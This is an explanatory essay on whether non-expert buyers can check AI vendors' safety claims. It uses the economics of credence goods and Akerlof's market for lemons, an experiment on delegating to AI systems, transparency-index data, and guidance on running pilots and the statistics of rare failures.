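# Can Buyers Without Technical Expertise Verify the Safety Claims of AI Vendors?

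## What a safety claim is and why a buyer may not be able to check it

Schools, hospitals, local councils and companies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems to mark homework, write up medical consultations, screen job applicants and answer questions from the public. The vendor is the company that sells the system, whether or not it built the underlying AI model. Vendors usually say something about safety. A safety claim is a vendor's statement that its system will not cause a given kind of harm, or will do so only at a stated rate. Many buyers have no staff who can test such a claim.

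Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows something about the product's quality that the buyer does not. They have studied it since 1970, mostly through used cars, repairs and medicine. How much of that work applies to AI depends partly on what the vendor is claiming, because claims vary widely in what it takes to check them.

### Five kinds of claim

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by looking it over before paying, but must use an experience good, such as wine, before judging it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that the term now covers two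 situations. In one, a car owner can see that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. In the other, a shopper who wants tuna caught without harming dolphins knows what to ask for but never finds out whether the tin contains it.

Even claims about an error rate, which look the easiest to check, can be hard to verify. A vendor might claim that its note-taking tool for doctors puts a false statement in no more than one note in a thousand. Doctors read the notes, so the tool is an experience good, at least for the errors they notice. But even if the tool made no mistakes, a hospital would have to check about 3,000 notes before it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier evidence that users struggle to verify an algorithm's predictions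 both before and after use, and that explanations of the output can make matters worse.

Claims of fairness between groups are harder to check. Suppose a vendor says its recruitment tool shortlists equally qualified men and women at the same rate. To check this, an employer needs hundreds of decisions, a record of each applicant's sex, and an independent judgment of who was qualified, including among the applicants it rejected and never saw at work. A large employer might gather this evidence in a year or two, which would make the claim an experience good, but for a school that hires four teachers a year it will remain a credence good.

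A data security claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. A homework app's vendor may promise that no outsider can read pupils' messages. A leak would prove the promise false, but three years without a known leak would be only weak evidence that it is true, since the app may have been insecure without anyone attacking it, or someone may have read the messages without leaving a trace. A real check requires access to the vendor's systems, which few vendors would give a single school.

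A buyer can partly test claims about resistance to misuse before paying. If a vendor says that its chatbot will not give pupils instructions for making a weapon, a teacher can ask it for some. A refusal shows only that the chatbot refused that teacher. The school wants to know how it would respond to the most determined pupil using a trick from the internet, and finding that out takes someone skilled at attacking such systems. Even a skilled attacker can only report the attacks that worked, and cannot show that no others exist.

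The last kind of claim is about the company's own conduct, for instance that it tests every new model for dangerous abilities and holds back any that fails. As in the dolphin case, the product that reaches the buyer may be identical whether or not the company kept its word, so testing the product won't settle the question, and somebody has to examine the company itself.

AI safety products can also be credence goods in the way car repairs are, when a vendor advises a buyer on how much protection it needs. A council that pays for the premium safety package and then has no incidents cannot tell whether the basic one would have been enough. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, attribute this difficulty to the same seller diagnosing the problem and selling the remedy. Some evidence suggests that a buyer's expertise matters. A Swiss study cited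 by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* found that an average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may also be healthier or warier of surgery, so overselling may not explain the whole gap.

### Missing information and information that is hard to extract

If a vendor handed over everything it had, a buyer could largely check its claims about company conduct and data security, because the vendor has the relevant facts. Full disclosure would mostly not be enough for claims about error rates and misuse. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) uses the Volkswagen diesel scandal to explain why. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had, since 2008, sold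 small diesel cars whose engines ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted on most roads. Reports about Fiat described an emission control system that switched off after 22 minutes of driving, when the German test lasted 20. The regulators had the cars, and a different test would have found the pollution. But any test covers only a few of the countless possible driving conditions, and the manufacturers knew which ones.

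Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that for any finite test of a task with unlimited possible inputs, there exists a model that gets every test item right and every other item wrong. This is a worst case. A score on a random sample is a good guide to later performance, provided that whoever built the model did so independently of the sample. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a vendor with an impressive score could have seen the test or tuned the system towards it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since engineers who work towards a measure for long enough may come to treat it as the definition of quality. Buchsbaum and colleagues discuss three remedies, all of which keep the test away from the seller: writing a fresh test each time, using each test on a single day only (as American college entrance exams do), and using cryptography to compute a score without revealing the test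 to the seller or the model to the buyer. A school cannot do any of these by itself at a reasonable price.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the best-known account of what happens when buyers know they cannot tell good products from bad. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

Suppose that buyers value a safe AI system at 100 and an unsafe one at 20, and that a safe system costs a vendor 70 to supply and an unsafe one 10. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell, and a safe system would create 30 of value per sale and an unsafe one 10. Now suppose that buyers cannot tell them apart but know that half the vendors sell safe systems. A system is then worth 60 to them on average, so they will offer at most 60. At that price, unsafe vendors profit, but safe vendors lose 10 on every sale and leave the market. Buyers can predict this, so they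 conclude that the remaining vendors are unsafe and offer at most 20. Safe systems go unsold, and the 30 of value that each sale would have created is lost.

Safe vendors stay in the market only if the price buyers offer covers their cost of 70. If a share *s* of vendors is safe, buyers offer the average value, 20 + 80*s*, so at least 62.5% of vendors must be safe. Below that share, safe vendors leave. Above it, they stay, but the price pays them less than their systems are worth and pays the other vendors more. The threshold rises with the cost of supplying a safe system, from 25% at a cost of 40 to 87.5% at a cost of 90. Autor (2004) applies the same argument to used cars in the lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* and finds that good cars vanish once lemons exceed 40%.

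In Akerlof's own, bleaker version, car quality is spread evenly, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car should sell. But at any price *p*, only owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth *p*/2 to its owner and three quarters of *p* to a buyer, who declines. This holds at every price, so no cars are sold. Adverse selection is economists' term for this process, in which hidden quality leaves a market with mostly its worse sellers.

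This result depends on buyers being suspicious. If buyers in the first example wrongly believed that 80% of vendors were safe, they would offer 84, the safe vendors would stay, and half the buyers would pay 84 for something worth 20. The market would look healthy from outside, with many sales and good firms in business, until the harm appeared.

A reliable check brings safe vendors back into the market if it is cheap enough. A vendor that can prove its system is safe can sell it for 100, and since supplying the system costs 70, it can spend up to 30 on proof. A check that costs 25 is therefore worth buying, but one that costs 35 is not, however accurate it is. Vendors will pay less than 30 where most of the market is already safe. If 80% of vendors are safe and the price is 84, proof adds only 16 to what a safe vendor can charge, so none would buy a check that costs 25. Akerlof listed guarantees,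 brand names, chains and licensing as institutions that arise to deal with buyers' uncertainty about quality.

### Signals and silence

A safe vendor cannot distinguish itself just by saying that it is safe, because an unsafe vendor can say so just as easily. Once some sellers lie, such statements become what economists call cheap talk. *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* (Streb and Torrens, 2012) examines this effect of dishonesty. Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, showed that a good seller can do better by sending a signal, which is something worth doing for a good seller but not for a bad one. His example was education. Employers can learn something about people's ability from their education, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get through.

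In the AI example, a safe vendor will pay up to 30 for a convincing signal. An unsafe vendor will pay up to 80, because the signal would let it sell at 100 instead of 20. The signal therefore works only if it costs the safe vendor less than 30 and the unsafe vendor more than 80. A glossy safety report fails this test because it costs both vendors the same. A warranty might pass, because a vendor whose system fails often would pay out often.

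Most real signals are imperfect because some unsafe vendors send them too, so what a buyer can learn from one depends on how much more often safe vendors send it. Suppose again that half the vendors are safe, and that 90% of them display some badge. If 80% of the unsafe vendors display it too, a buyer who sees the badge should raise its estimate of the chance that the vendor is safe from 50% to 53% and offer about 62, which still does not cover a safe vendor's costs. If only 30% of the unsafe vendors have the badge, the chance rises to 75%, the offer rises to 80, and safe vendors can trade. For safe vendors to trade when half the market is safe, they must be at least five-thirds as likely as unsafe ones to have the badge. If only one vendor in five is safe, they must be nearly seven times as likely. A buyer who hears that all the reputable vendors have a certain badge therefore also needs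 to know what share of unsafe vendors have it.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a more optimistic argument in 1981, that good sellers will volunteer evidence and eventually all sellers will have to. Suppose thirty vendors fall into five groups of six, with systems worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a fully informed buyer, and each can publish a trustworthy test result for free. If all of them keep quiet, buyers pay the average, 60, so the vendors at 100 and 80 publish. The remaining systems are worth 40 on average, so the vendors at 60 publish too. That lowers the average to 30, and the vendors at 40 publish. Only the worst group stays silent, and buyers correctly infer that its systems are worth 20. Autor calls this the full disclosure principle and describes it as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result, in which bad products drag down good ones. Which result holds depends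 on whether sellers have a credible way to prove what they know.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the evidence with a focus on healthcare, education and finance, report that the unravelling this argument predicts often fails to occur. If it occurred reliably, a non-expert buyer could simply assume the worst about anything a vendor does not publish. It fails for several reasons, most of which apply to AI.

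If a trustworthy test costs each of the thirty vendors 25, the top two groups still publish, but a vendor at 60 would net only 35 by publishing and gets 40 by staying quiet, so it stays quiet, as do vendors with much worse systems. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (Long, 2023) shows that a certifier that sets its own fee would choose one that keeps the lower half of the market out. The certifier could earn even more by making its certificates less accurate, since weaker sellers would then pay for a chance of a flattering result.

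A vendor may not have the information, and buyers may know that this is possible. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this exception to Ronald Dye, who showed in 1985 that withholding information then looks the same as not having it. Suppose testing is free again, but one vendor in six, in every group, has never run the test. Of the thirty vendors, five are silent because they have no result to publish, and five because their result was 20. The untested systems are worth 60 on average, so the average across all ten silent vendors is 40. Buyers cannot tell the ten apart and pay 40 for each system, which is twice what the systems that scored 20 are worth. This exception seems to apply especially to products built on another company's model, because their vendors can very plausibly say that they never tested for some harm.

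Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that vendors of good and bad products alike may also withhold product information even when disclosure is free, because well-informed buyers are more sensitive to price, which lowers all vendors' profits.

A vendor may also disclose only the facts that favor it. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart projecting that one model will cost less over its lifetime, including purchase and fuel, than some of its competitors. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer should still wonder about the furnaces it leaves out. Erlei and colleagues expect the same of AI vendors, who can advertise the benchmarks on which they do well and say less about limitations, safety risks or performance on unfamiliar data. A buyer can treat an omission as a warning sign only if it knows what the vendor could have published, and non-expert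 buyers often don't.

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have another reason to stay silent about dangers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses a laboratory that has verifiable evidence that its own model is dangerous. A public warning lets others defend themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead, and the competitor may speed up in response. The laboratories with the biggest lead lose most from that, so in Ding's analysis they withhold warnings more often. The paper's starting point is the AI company Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The chief executive of its rival OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The paper is theoretical, and Ding acknowledges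 that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. If the theory is right, customers who take silence to mean that there was no danger to report will be wrong most often about the most advanced companies.

Apart from these exceptions, the argument from silence works only if the seller has something verifiable to publish. Error rates can meet this requirement, but the argument doesn't apply to a promise about how a company will behave next year, because the company can't publish anything now that would verify it.

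### Three problems that look alike

Everything from Akerlof onwards concerns the situation where the vendor knows something the buyer does not. People often use the same words for two other situations, which need different remedies.

Sometimes neither the buyer nor the vendor knows whether a system is safe. Perhaps nobody has found out how a chatbot behaves after four hours of conversation with a distressed teenager. Akerlof found that trade continues when both sides have the same estimate of quality. In the AI example, a vendor that cannot tell which sort of system it has built expects to pay 40 to supply it, the average of the two costs, and buyers offer 60, so both gain on average. Safe products are not driven out, but half the systems sold are unsafe, and a disclosure rule will not help because there is nothing to disclose until somebody tests the systems. A vendor may put off testing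 because a bad result would give it something to hide, and not knowing is an acceptable excuse while many other vendors are also untested.

In other cases the harm falls on third parties. Suppose a council buys a system to flag suspicious benefit claims, and the people it wrongly flags go without money for a month. If 50 of the harm from an unsafe system falls on claimants instead of the council, the council values the unsafe system at 70 and the safe one at 100. Supplying them still costs 10 and 70, so the unsafe system leaves 60 for the council and the vendor to divide, and the safe one leaves 30. A council with perfect information would choose the unsafe system, so no test report would change its choice. That choice is bad overall because, once the harm to claimants is counted, the unsafe system creates only 10 of value and the safe one creates 30.

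The Volkswagen case involved more than one of these problems. Drivers who wanted a clean car had no practical way to find out that theirs wasn't. Many others presumably would not have paid much more for cleaner exhaust even if they had known, since other people breathe most of it.

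## The view that AI is a market for lemons

Erlei and colleagues argue that AI products sold to ordinary users form a market for lemons, because customers face many systems that look alike and using one teaches them little about the others. Vendors of weak systems copy the prices of vendors of strong ones. Some can also advertise real high scores, since a system can do well on a public benchmark and fail on the customer's own data, perhaps because its training data came from a different population. The argument does not depend on AI companies being unusually dishonest. The US government's health IT office has also used it.

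The case gets stronger if vendors can choose how safe to make their systems. In Akerlof's model, each seller's quality is fixed and good sellers leave, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose instead that a vendor spends 70 to supply each safe system but could skip the safety work and spend only 10. If customers can't see the difference, the price stays the same and the vendor keeps the extra 60. A conscientious vendor then has to compete with rivals that spend the 60 on speed, features or discounts, all of which customers can see. Economists call this moral hazard, and it can leave buyers with unsafe systems even if no company exits the market.

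### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested how people behave in such a market. They recruited 330 people online, most of them unfamiliar with the tasks, and gave each 30 yes-or-no decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, a participant could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. In earlier studies, people working alone on such tasks were right 50–60% of the time. Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had earned it.

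The pool contained three, six or nine bad systems. Participants knew that the number would not change, but they did not know what it was. The systems were replaced after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score, which was high for all the good systems and for a third of the bad ones. A final group of 30 people, who faced nine bad systems, also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

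The value of the score depends on how many systems are bad. With three bad systems, seven good systems and one bad one score high, so a high scorer has a seven in eight chance of being good. With six bad systems, the chance is four in six, and with nine, it is one in four. The table shows the resulting chance of a right answer and how often participants delegated, pooling those who saw only names with those who saw the score.

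| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a high scorer is good | Right answers from a random system | Right answers from a high scorer | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 25% | 23% | 34% | 33% |

Someone who is right 55% of the time alone and sees no scores should always delegate to AI when three of the ten systems are bad, and never when six or nine are. Participants delegated less when more systems were bad, but they used AI too little when most systems were good and still delegated a third of their decisions when nine were bad. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their guesses did not improve significantly over the 30 rounds.

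The score had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, although with only 50 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate one. But seeing the score cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a bad system by about 90% with three bad systems, 60% with six and 55% with nine. Participants who saw it got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten with three bad systems and 0.8 more with six. With nine, the gain was about 0.3, which could be due to chance.

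Even the people who could identify the good system with certainty delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They got about five fewer answers right out of thirty than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI may explain why they didn't delegate more.

These results fit the first half of the lemons argument better than the second. Hidden quality did hurt people, and a trustworthy but incomplete score helped them. But Akerlof's result depends on buyers who suspect low quality, and these participants barely noticed how many systems were bad. In a real market with such customers, bad systems would keep selling. Low demand is also weak evidence of a lemons market, since people held back from using AI even when nothing was hidden.

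### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment measured accuracy, and safety is harder to judge. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is far worse than a coin toss, and a user free to do the opposite of what it advised would be right 85% of the time. An unsafe product in a school or hospital is probably different, since it may work well for months and then fail badly once. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that people might underestimate such risks even with full information.

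The experiment also had no sellers. Prices were fixed, and no vendor could leave the market, cut its safety spending or decide what to publish. The experiment therefore could not have produced the collapse in Akerlof's model, which Erlei and colleagues call a "death spiral".

Participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right, whereas a council may never learn whether its chatbot gave a resident dangerous advice. They were told exactly how often a bad system carried a high score, which real buyers can rarely find out. Real buyers have some advantages too, since they can read reviews, ask colleagues and keep a vendor that has served them well. The experiment shows that people can use an honest signal, but it did not measure how often the AI market provides one.

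### How much AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure how much the companies that build large general-purpose models tell the public. It awards one point for each of 100 pieces of information, from the data used in training to the company's policy on reporting misuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 41 points. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

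Much of the fall from 58 to 41 may come from a harder test rather than growing secrecy. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged, and scored companies that had not been in the index before. But other evidence of growing secrecy does not depend on the scoring. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published its training's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

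The most relevant gap for buyers is in test results. Most of the companies publish some safety evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them, and only some allow outside testing before a model's release. According to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so buyers cannot rule out that a model was trained on the test questions.

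All this is evidence of hidden information, which a lemons market requires, but it is not evidence that the hidden quality is bad. The index does not measure safety. IBM's models are not necessarily safer than those of Google or Anthropic, which scored in the middle, and companies earn some points for disclosing facts, such as water use, that have no bearing on the risk to a school's pupils. The index also covers only what companies disclose publicly, and a large customer may learn more by asking.

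The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored well above the rest, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions than consumers do. Three of them, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, had the highest scores. This is mildly encouraging for organisations that buy AI, but four companies are a small sample and may not be typical. Microsoft and Cohere, which also sell to businesses, declined to take part, and one company that refused said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers.

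The largest companies cluster in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If buyers rewarded openness, some of these companies would presumably compete on it. Buyers may not reward it because they cannot interpret the information, as the lemons view implies, or because they care more about price and performance. The index scores are consistent with either explanation.

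### Invented AI

Some sellers lie about their technology. Morris (2025) reported in April that the US Justice Department had indicted Albert Saniger, former chief executive of the shopping app Nate. Saniger allegedly told investors that AI could complete a purchase on any retail site with very little human help. Prosecutors say overseas contract workers placed all the orders by hand (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

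This is fraud, and it bears only indirectly on the lemons question. The prosecutor named investors as the victims. Customers who used Nate to buy shoes presumably got their shoes, and could not tell whether a person or software had placed the order. The use of AI was therefore a credence feature of the service, as dolphin-friendly fishing is of tinned tuna. It may also have mattered for safety, since an order contains personal details that customers did not expect strangers to handle.

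A lemons market can exist without fraud, because vendors of bad products need only keep quiet about their flaws, and fraud can occur even where most products are good. The main link between the two is the damage that lies do to honest sellers, which Akerlof counted as part of the cost of dishonesty. The prosecutor in the Nate case made a similar point, saying that such deception "undermines trust in the tech sector as a whole". A few such cases can show that deception happens, but not how common it is, since prosecutors bring only the cases they discover and think they can win. Prosecution also helps honest vendors by making lying riskier, but mostly for lies that are as easy to check as Nate's. Someone could count Nate's contract workers, but a vendor that overstates how carefully it tested its model is much harder to catch.

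### Cheap models from China

A larger development is the spread of Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House of Representatives committees found that American firms, from startups to the largest corporations, were adopting these models because they were inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an account of the findings by the news agency IANS, Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and the food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each.

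This resembles Akerlof's story in that cheap products of uncertain safety displace expensive ones, but Airbnb and DoorDash are expert buyers. They employ engineers who evaluate models before using them, and they know where the models come from. Airbnb's chief executive said publicly that the company relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", and the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to the company about his statement in April. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026), the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If Montgomery is right, more information would not change what they buy, particularly where the harm would fall on their users or on national security.

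Cursor, a widely used coding tool, is a closer example of hidden quality. Its maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. IANS says that the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Customers who cared about the model's origin had no obvious way to check it. The committee warns in its report that a model can pass through several products in this way, and the chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" to help buyers trace what is inside a product.

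But a model's origin is not the same as its quality, and Composer 2 may have been as safe as its rivals. The committee's stronger claim is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, even Airbnb is a non-expert buyer for those properties. The chairmen are promoting a policy of American alternatives and limits on Chinese models. However, open weights let any skilled outsider examine a model, which the makers of closed models do not allow. One expert's discovery can inform every other customer if the expert publishes it, as the developer who exposed Composer 2's origin did.

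### Reputation, repeat purchases and ignorance

Critics of the lemons view point out that large vendors have reputations to lose. This protects buyers only if they are likely enough to find out about bad quality. Suppose that a trusted vendor sells safe systems at 100 and, after costs of 70, earns 30 a year from each customer. If it secretly drops the safety work, it earns 90 a year until customers find out, and nothing after that. Suppose also that it values the same profit 10% less for each year it has to wait. Honesty is then worth 300 in total. Cheating is worth 321 if customers have a 20% chance of finding out each year, but only 277 if they have a 25% chance, so it is more profitable than honesty only when the chance is below about 22%.

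Reputation should therefore work well for faults that users see. Doctors who read AI-written notes would probably spot a careless vendor within months. It should work much less well for data security, where a weakness can go unnoticed for years, or for promises about internal testing, which perhaps only a former employee could expose. It also works less well when buyers don't see which company made the underlying model. The transparency index suggests that a well-known name does little to prevent secrecy. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI disclosed the most in 2023 and the least in 2025. The change in indicators may explain some of their fall, but the other four companies faced the same change.

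Buyers also purchase repeatedly, which gives a vendor that wants its contract renewed a reason to behave well. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' study made 30 decisions and learned little, but this is not a fair test of the objection, because the systems changed each time and a real customer can renew with the same vendor. When harms are rare, though, a customer learns very little from each renewal. Suppose that an unsafe system causes a serious incident at one customer in twenty each year, and a safe one at one customer in two hundred. A school that initially thought its vendor's system equally likely to be either should raise its estimate that the system is safe only from 50% to 56% after five years without an incident. Across 400 customers, the unsafe system would cause about 20 incidents a year and the safe one about two. That difference is clear once the incidents are counted together,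 so much depends on whether customers hear about each other's incidents. Vendors also update their models often, so a five-year record may be for a system that no longer exists.

The third objection is that vendors of frontier models may not know the risks themselves. Where that is true, Akerlof's model does not apply, because it assumes that sellers know more than buyers. The objection is most convincing for unfamiliar dangers in the newest models, and much weaker for a tool that writes up medical consultations, whose vendor has probably seen complaints from dozens of hospitals. Even a vendor that does not know how dangerous its model is knows how hard it looked for risks, how many people tested the model, and which problems it left unfixed. Buyers may also know things the vendor does not. A hospital knows its own patients better than the vendor does, and a system that is safe elsewhere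 may not be safe there, so judging its safety takes knowledge from both.

### What a lemons market would look like in data

To test the lemons model on used cars, a researcher could compare the repair bills of cars that were sold with those of similar cars whose owners kept them. If the model fits, the sold cars should have higher bills. A similar test for AI would need data on prices and sales over several years, and a measure of each product's safety that buyers did not have when they bought it.

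If Akerlof's model fits, safer products should cost no more than unsafe ones with the same visible features, and a price gap should open once a reliable check becomes available. Safer vendors should also be leaving markets where buyers cannot test, such as schools, and staying in those where buyers can, such as large banks. If the moral hazard version fits instead, vendors should stay in both markets but spend less on safety in products for schools.

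Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years, so the market is not collapsing as it does in the bleakest version of Akerlof's model. But sales could grow just as fast if buyers were too trusting, so total sales would not be enough to show whether AI is a market for lemons.

Nobody seems to have made these measurements. Erlei and colleagues simulated their market, and the transparency index includes neither prices nor any measure of safety. Even sales are hard to count. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and IANS notes that spending is therefore a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

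A simpler study could at least test whether schools buy less safe products because they lack information about safety or because they want to save money. Researchers could give half of a group of schools independent safety results for the products they were considering, then compare what the two halves bought. If the informed schools chose safer products, missing information was part of the problem. If they chose the same products as the others, they were probably buying on price, or did not understand or believe the results. Erlei and colleagues' participants moved to better systems when they saw a score, but they personally earned a bonus for every right answer, whereas a school would often be paying extra for a benefit that went mostly to its pupils.

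## The view that buyers can check for themselves, by pilots and reference customers

In Akerlof's market, buyers know the average quality of what is on sale but not the quality of the particular item they are considering. Organisations that buy AI can often learn more, because a vendor may let them try the system on their own work for a few weeks before they commit, in a limited trial called a pilot.

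The case for relying on pilots is that judging a result usually takes less knowledge than producing it. A teacher who doesn't know how a marking tool works can still see that it gave a muddled essay top marks, and knows better than most engineers which mistakes would hurt a pupil. The teacher also has essays the vendor has never seen, so the tool can't score well on them by having trained on the test questions. The law firm Reed Smith's *AI Validity Frameworks* similarly suggests that buyers pilot several suppliers' tools on real-world data, because developers often test a tool on a narrow task and then make broad claims for it.

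Pilots could also protect customers who don't run them, as long as vendors sell everyone the same system. If enough customers test before paying, unsafe vendors lose sales.

### How to run a pilot

A hospital that wants a tool to draft patient notes, for example, first has to define the harm it is looking for, because two doctors may disagree about whether a missing allergy counts as an error. A workable definition might be any statement or omission that could lead to the wrong treatment if nobody corrected it. The hospital's own doctors should write the definition and include examples.

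The hospital then takes a random sample of its ordinary cases to measure how often the tool fails. It should also test cases that staff expect to be difficult, such as patients with several illnesses or consultations through an interpreter, to find where the tool fails. It should count these separately because they would inflate the overall failure rate. The vendor should not see either set in advance. Vendors often adjust a tool during a pilot, which can improve it, but the hospital then needs new cases for the final scoring. Otherwise it repeats the regulators' mistake with Volkswagen, whose engineers knew in advance how its cars would be tested.

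The hospital's doctors, not the vendor's staff, should do the scoring. If they also score notes written by colleagues, without knowing which are which, the hospital learns whether the tool's notes are worse than its current ones. Sweeney (2026), a consultant, warns in the opinion piece *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* that small flaws can go unnoticed in a pilot when nobody has agreed on a baseline.

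Before it sees any results, the hospital should also write down how many failures it will accept. By the end of a pilot, staff have spent months on the tool and somebody senior has backed it, so almost any result can look good enough. One possible rule is to buy only if 300 random notes contain no more than two harmful errors. If the tool passes, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful errors is below about 2.1%.

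The hospital has to repeat this local validation, as hospitals call a test on their own patients, after each major update, since the vendor may have replaced the underlying model. Reusing the old cases saves work because the doctors have already worked out what a good note would contain, but the vendor must never see those cases.

Checking 300 notes at five minutes each takes 25 hours. A hospital can spare that time. A small school might not be able to, but ten schools that use the same tool for the same purpose could each score 30 essays.

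### The arithmetic of rare failures

One hospital's pilot shows how much a careful buyer can learn. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), a synopsis of a journal article, doctors tried a tool that drafts discharge summaries and used its text in 57% of 384 discharges. They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, judging that 88 had no potential for harm, one was likely to cause moderate harm, and none was likely to cause severe harm or death.

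A buyer that checks 100 summaries and finds no severe errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. This estimate comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If each output has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. At a 3% rate, a hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year could still get 600 severe errors a year.

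| Claimed failure rate | Outputs to check without finding a failure | Expert time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

These numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the sample resembles the work the tool will do later and the experts notice every failure. If the experts notice only half, they need to check twice as many outputs. Honest vendors are also likely to fail the test. A tool that fails once in 1,000 outputs on average, as its vendor claims, has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. Even a tool that fails a third as often has a 63% chance. A buyer that wants to be fair has to check more outputs and allow a few failures.

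Disproving a claim takes much less work than confirming one. If a vendor claims one failure in 100,000 outputs and the buyer finds one in the first 1,000, either the claim is wrong or the buyer has seen an event that had about a 1% chance of happening.

### Pieces Technologies

The best-documented case of a doubtful error rate involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. In August 2023, the company announced that its system had written a million summaries in seven months with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, a rate it guaranteed by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI system generates.

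The claims that led to the company's settlement with Texas were much bolder. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a law firm's summary of the case, quotes marketing that put the severe hallucination rate at "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000". The 2023 announcement's headline figure was "<.001", with no percent sign, which is a hundred times higher. Pieces said in 2023 that its error rate was improving rapidly, so the product may have improved that much. Still, a hospital that had seen both figures had good reason to ask about the difference.

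On 18 September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies and said its investigation had found that the metrics were "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said the announcement misrepresented the agreement, which carried no financial penalty. No court ruled on the allegation, so it remains unclear whether the figure was wrong, or by how much.

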